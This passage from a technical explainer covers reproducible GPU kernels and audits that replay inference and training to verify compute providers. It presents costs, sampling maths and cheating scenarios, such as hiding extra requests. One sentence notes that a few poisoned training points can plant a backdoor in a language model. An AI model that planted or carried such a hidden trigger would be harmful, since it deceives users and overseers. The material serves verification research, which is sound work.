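Yang and colleagues also wrote a program that decides whether two compiled kernels always give the same bits. It reads NVIDIA or AMD GPU assembly code, a readable form of the compiled program. For each output, it builds a tree showing which numbers the kernel adds and in what order. It ignores differences that can't affect rounding, such as a + b versus b + a, and reduces the tree to a short signature. Two kernels with the same signature give the same bits.

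When the program can't interpret an instruction, it treats the kernels as different unless the instruction's text matches. It may therefore reject a pair whose outputs match, but it shouldn't accept a pair whose outputs differ. In tests on 51,152 compiled configurations for the GB300, it didn't wrongly accept any pair. For ordinary matrix multiplication, it correctly placed all 6,304 configurations in one group, which supports the earlier observation that tile sizes can sometimes change without changing the bits. It was much too strict with attention, reporting 2,655 groups when the outputs formed only 266.

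An engine could use this check to search for the fastest kernel among those that produce the required bits. However, the guarantee extends only to the assembly code. NVIDIA's assembler then turns that code into machine instructions, and Yang and colleagues note that it may regroup additions when it determines that this is safe.

### Delaying threads to expose timing faults

Kernels can also vary because of a race, in which one thread reads or writes memory before another has finished with it. Such a fault may appear only with unusual timing, so ordinary repeats can miss it. RESOLVE, the system by Vedadi Gargary and colleagues, makes unusual timing more likely. Its determinism tester works directly on the compiled program, so it doesn't need the source code:

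1. It counts the kernel's memory accesses.
2. It records a sample of them to find where two threads use the same memory and at least one of them writes.
3. It delays some threads at those places and compares the contents of memory, byte for byte, with those from an undisturbed run.

Testing took a median of 88 seconds per kernel. Requiring determinism ruled out few legitimate designs, since only one of the 100 AI-written kernels in the benchmark used floating-point atomic additions.

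To measure what the tester misses, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had an AI agent add synchronization faults to these kernels, for instance by removing a barrier. The tester detected 92 of 143 faults. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the output and 3 were in code that never ran. The other 20 involved threads in the same group of 32, whose relative timing the tester can't change.

The tester keeps the input and its shape fixed, so it checks only run-to-run determinism, not batch invariance. RESOLVE can also prove that an optimized kernel computes the same function as a reference, but the proof assumes exact real arithmetic and doesn't show that the two give the same bits.

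Delays mattered more for mega-kernels, which combine large parts of a model into one kernel. The tester found four causes of varying output in three such programs, three of which appeared consistently only with delays. Two of the four causes were clear bugs: a faulty barrier and a buffer that several thread blocks overwrote. The other two were in mixture-of-experts routing, where the order in which thread blocks arrived determined which tokens a full expert dropped. AI agents repaired all four. Three repairs changed the running time by less than 2%, and the fourth made one of the routing kernels 10.5% slower.

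## Which of these costs must a verifiable system pay?

A prover who serves a language model can use ordinary run-to-run deterministic kernels instead of batch-invariant ones if the prover records the batch size at every step. For random audits, this usually adds less overhead. Batch-invariant kernels are more useful for checking a single answer. Training offers less choice because its gradient kernels may use atomic additions, whose order can't be recovered from recorded batch sizes.

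### EigenAI makes each answer repeatable on its own

The commercial service EigenAI aims to make every answer repeatable from its request alone. A request specifies the software container, the GPU model, the driver version, the decoding settings and the random seed. The operator runs the request, encrypts it and the answer, and publishes both with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each. Alves and colleagues built its engine on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, and added matrix kernels that always sum in the same tree order.

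In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat the request, and a mismatch alone doesn't penalize the operator. In a full challenge, the committee described earlier works inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a computer that hide data from the computer's owner. The answer stands if at least two thirds of the committee get the same bytes.

The operator's stake reduces the number of checks needed to deter cheating. Suppose an operator gains G from a false answer that goes unchallenged, loses a stake S if caught, and faces a challenge on each false answer with probability π. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − π)G − πS, which is negative when π is greater than G/(G + S). If the stake is 99 times the gain, the operator loses money on average when more than 1% of false answers are challenged.

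Alves and colleagues report that deterministic kernels add 1.8% to the time of a complete inference run on an H100, so r is about 1.02. That is far below the usual 1.2 to 1.6 for the batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang, but it may not hold on a busy server. The test used batches of 8 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, and compared against NVIDIA's cuBLAS kernels rather than an engine such as vLLM. The evidence for batch invariance is also limited, because the outputs were shown to match only when the batch size changed by up to 20%, which for a batch of 8 means sizes from 7 to 9.

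Hardware faults can also cause mismatches. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some varying outputs to faulty memory and now require operators to turn on error correction. Without it, an honest operator could lose its stake because of a bad memory chip.

### Recording the batch size instead

Ordinary kernels don't need to be replaced if the verifier can recreate the conditions in which they ran. Cankaya lists five facts that the prover has to record:

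- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the service uses
- how the model is divided among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
- the versions of CUDA, PyTorch, the attention library and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes while the server is running. Recording it takes one integer per forward pass, so a server that performs 50 decode steps per second and stores each size in two bytes would produce about 8.6 MB of logs a day. Alternatively, the prover can keep whole batches and skip the separate log.

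Some engines process new prompts (prefill) and continue existing answers (decode) in the same forward pass. The prover then also has to record whether each entry was in prefill or decode and how long it was, because these determine the kernels' input shapes. Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs avoids this. Cankaya's list covers only rounding, so a verifier also needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce randomly sampled tokens.

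Logging one integer per step may not be enough even for pure decode, because the number of attention splits can also depend on the requests' lengths. A safer log would include every request's length. It could still be compact, because in ordinary decoding each length grows by one token per step, so the prover would only have to record when each request joined and left the batch.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list for exact replay, which includes the tokenizer version, the scheduler's limits, the order of requests and the state of the prefix cache. It describes these records as necessary but not a guarantee. The prefix cache matters more with ordinary kernels than with batch-invariant ones, because ordinary kernels produce keys and values whose bits depend on the batch. If a request reuses these keys and values from an earlier turn of a conversation, the verifier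 has to replay that turn too, or the prover has to store them.

With batch-invariant kernels, the prover has less to record, but it still has to record the GPU model, weights, software and how the work is divided among GPUs. For some models it may also have to record prompt chunks and cache reuse, since both changed the bitwise results in Qin and colleagues' tests of the engines' deterministic modes. Both methods also require the verifier to reproduce one specific setup. *DiFR* notes that users may want to compare providers that use different GPUs and engines, where exact equality is not available and the verifier has to accept small differences.

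### Batch-invariant kernels can hide extra work

Sensitivity to batch size can help an inspector detect unreported requests. Suppose an agreement limits what a data centre may compute, and the prover reports a batch of 32 requests but secretly adds eight more. Ordinary kernels may round the 32 reported answers differently in a batch of 40, and then a replay of only the 32 reported requests will not match. With batch-invariant kernels, the 32 answers are the same with or without the hidden requests, so the inspector cannot detect the extra requests from those answers. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require the prover to use kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

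This check can miss a wrong batch size. In Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical bits in decode, and batch size made no difference to the long prompts mentioned earlier. A prover who knew which sizes agreed could therefore hide requests. The verifier also needs the prover's GPU model or an exact emulator, since hardware differences would otherwise mask a wrong batch size.

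The verifier must also replay decode one token at a time. Cankaya tried to check the decode batch size by processing the finished answer in a single prefill pass, but switching from decode to prefill changed the numbers about as much as a wrong batch size did. Kernels that give the same bits in prefill and decode avoid this extra work.

Hidden neighbours matter mainly for agreements that limit the total amount or purpose of computation. They don't matter to a customer who only wants to know whether the right model produced an answer.

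### How many answers to replay

With either method, an auditor can check a small random sample. The prover first publishes hashes of all its records, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the verifier has chosen. If a fraction p of the records is false, each random pick is honest with probability 1 − p, and all k picks are honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

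1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of records are false (p = 0.001) and the auditor replays 3,200 randomly chosen records (k = 3,200), the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 3,200 replays are enough for a small service or a huge one, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. However, the same 0.1% amounts to much more hidden work in a huge service.

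Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from 50 whole batches of 64. That is reasonable if the false records are scattered, but a prover could put them all in a few batches. If 0.1% of batches are entirely false and the rest are correct, the probability of detection with 50 random batches falls to about 5%. Getting back to 96% would take 3,200 batches, or 204,800 requests. Picking 3,200 single requests at random avoids this problem.

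Both samples are a small fraction of a large service's traffic. Cankaya uses figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. At 6,000 tokens per request, the sample of 3,200 requests is about 0.001% of that traffic, and the sample of 204,800 is about 0.06%. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server CPUs could do the smaller sample's arithmetic within a day, or at least 30 if they also have to imitate a GPU's rounding.

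### Comparing the total compute

A simple model combines the GPU time for serving and replay. Let the GPU time needed to serve all traffic with ordinary kernels be 1, s the share of traffic that the verifier replays, and B the batch size.

- With batch-invariant kernels, serving takes r and the replay takes rs, for a total of r(1 + s).
- With ordinary kernels and a log, replaying whole batches takes s, for a total of 1 + s.
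- If the verifier instead picks single requests, it has to rebuild a batch of the original size around each one and fill the other B − 1 places with padding. Each replay can cost as much as the whole batch, so the total is at most about 1 + sB. It is lower if several of the chosen requests come from the same batch and can share a replay.

As an illustration, the table below uses B = 64 and two values of r from the same test by Xin and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered chats offline on one H100. In that test, r was about 1.04 for their system, Detent, and about 1.20 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

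| Share replayed | Invariant kernels, r = 1.20 | Invariant kernels, r = 1.04 | Log, whole batches | Log, single requests (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.200 | 1.040 | 1.000 | 1.001 |
| 0.1% | 1.201 | 1.041 | 1.001 | 1.064 |
| 1% | 1.212 | 1.050 | 1.010 | 1.640 |
| 10% | 1.320 | 1.144 | 1.100 | 7.400 |

Logging with whole batches always takes the least compute, because invariant kernels slow all traffic, while the replay applies only to the sample. Logging with single requests takes more compute than invariant kernels once s exceeds (r − 1)/(B − r). With batches of 64, this threshold is about 0.06% for Detent and 0.3% for SGLang's mode.

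The whole-batch figure applies to batches whose requests start and finish together. With dynamic batching, replaying any stretch of traffic means rebuilding some requests that began earlier, so the true total would lie somewhere between the two logging columns. The model also leaves out storage and the time that batch-invariant kernels can save by checking an answer in one pass. These details hardly matter at a share of 0.001%, where neither replay method adds more than about 0.1%.

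Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. Logging with a small sample could meet the 1% target. SGLang's deterministic mode would miss even the 10% target in this test, because a server with r = 1.20 needs 20% more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

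Privacy can still be a reason to use batch-invariant kernels. An EigenAI customer who disputes an answer has only their own request, and the others in the batch belong to other customers. Padding could replace those other requests if the operator published the batch's shape at every step, though this is less safe for some mixture-of-experts models. A developer who already uses batch-invariant kernels for reinforcement learning also has little reason to switch them off, and in that case the slowdown isn't due to verification.

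### What exact replay of training requires

Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a single changed bit can affect every later step. To replay step 500, a verifier needs the exact state after step 499, which includes more than the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the running averages of past gradients and the step counter kept by the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights), along with the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number state and the position in the training data. Leaving out any of these can change the next step even if the weights are correct.

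A complete starting state and a log of batch shapes are still not enough to reproduce a training step exactly if the gradient kernels use atomic additions. Training can use these additions in the attention gradients discussed earlier and, according to Cankaya, in the weight gradients of normalization layers. The prover could record how individual numbers were rounded, but Badash and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind needs a lot of storage. The practical solution is to use deterministic gradient kernels throughout the run, since nobody can know in advance which steps the verifier will choose.

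Xia and colleagues measured what this adds to LoRA fine-tuning. The table shows the time ratio for a training step with deterministic kernels.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Hashing the training state and saving the records added less than 1%. The ratios rise with sequence length, which suggests attention causes much of the slowdown. They are well above the 1.05 to 1.12 estimated earlier for whole training steps with FlashAttention's deterministic modes on an H100, so better kernels could probably reduce them. With the deterministic settings, replays for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit on matching hardware and software.

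### Replaying a sample of training steps

In ReplayAudit, the provider hashes a record of each step and saves the full state every g steps. After the provider has committed to these records, the verifier picks steps at random and trains forward to each one from the last saved state before it. Each check takes (g + 1)/2 steps on average, or 3 for g = 5 and about 50 for g = 100. Saving the state more often shortens replay but uses more storage. A verifier can also pick whole intervals between saved states, so every replayed step counts as a check. The total is then r(1 + s), as it is for serving with batch-invariant kernels.

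Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on a 100-step run of Qwen2.5-7B with g = 5 and three deliberate violations. The verifier drew ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported that the weights didn't change. By then it had replayed 34 steps, some more than once, and had taken 145 seconds, while the original training took 363. Checking a tenth of the steps can therefore take much more than a tenth of the training time.

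Random sampling is also less reassuring for training than for serving. If one training step out of 200 is false, a random sample of ten steps has only a 5% chance of including it, though replaying the steps before each sampled step raises the chance somewhat. One false answer among thousands may do little harm when serving, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough in training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

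Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a false step by checking steps with unusual losses or weight changes more often. They compared this method with uniform sampling, using sample sizes chosen to give at least a 90% chance of hitting a false step. The audit took 49% and 67% less time than with uniform sampling in two cases where the provider had secretly raised the learning rate, but 38% more time when the provider had skipped updates, which didn't stand out. Choosing these sample sizes required knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

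### Replaying a cluster's work on one machine

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn want many volunteers to share the work of checking every training step. They trained Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, so that a volunteer can replay any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. Training uses RepOps, a library described in *Verde* (2025) that fixes the order of floating-point operations across different kinds of hardware.

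The order of the data must not depend on the number of GPUs either. Open-1B's training program arranges all the text into one numbered sequence of pieces before dividing it among the GPUs. With R GPUs, piece m goes to GPU m mod R, so changing R changes which GPU processes a piece but not which training step uses it. To replay a step, the volunteer's machine does each GPU's work in turn. It adds the gradients from each server's eight GPUs in ascending order, then combines the servers' totals in the same tree the cluster used.

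This made training much slower. On six servers with eight H100s each, ordinary PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens per second and Open-1B's software processed 217,500, so r was 5.2. Those speeds exclude hashing the model's state, which took about six seconds at each step. With hashing on, as in the actual training run, Open-1B's software processed 169,400 tokens per second, which raises r to 6.7 and the throughput loss to 85%.

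Even these ratios understate the slowdown for BF16, the usual number format, because Open-1B does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used BF16. When both used BF16, r was 8.8 on six servers and 12.2 on one. Integers probably help because their sums don't round, so RepOps can use the GPU's fast matrix units and still get the same result on other hardware.

Much of this slowdown comes from making replay possible on different hardware. A verifier with the prover's GPU model and software doesn't need that, so Xia and colleagues' ratios of 1.13 to 1.77 are a better guide to its overhead. For developers who already train with deterministic kernels, as DeepSeek and the makers of LongCat-Flash do, verification on matching hardware would add only the work of storing the records and replaying the sample.
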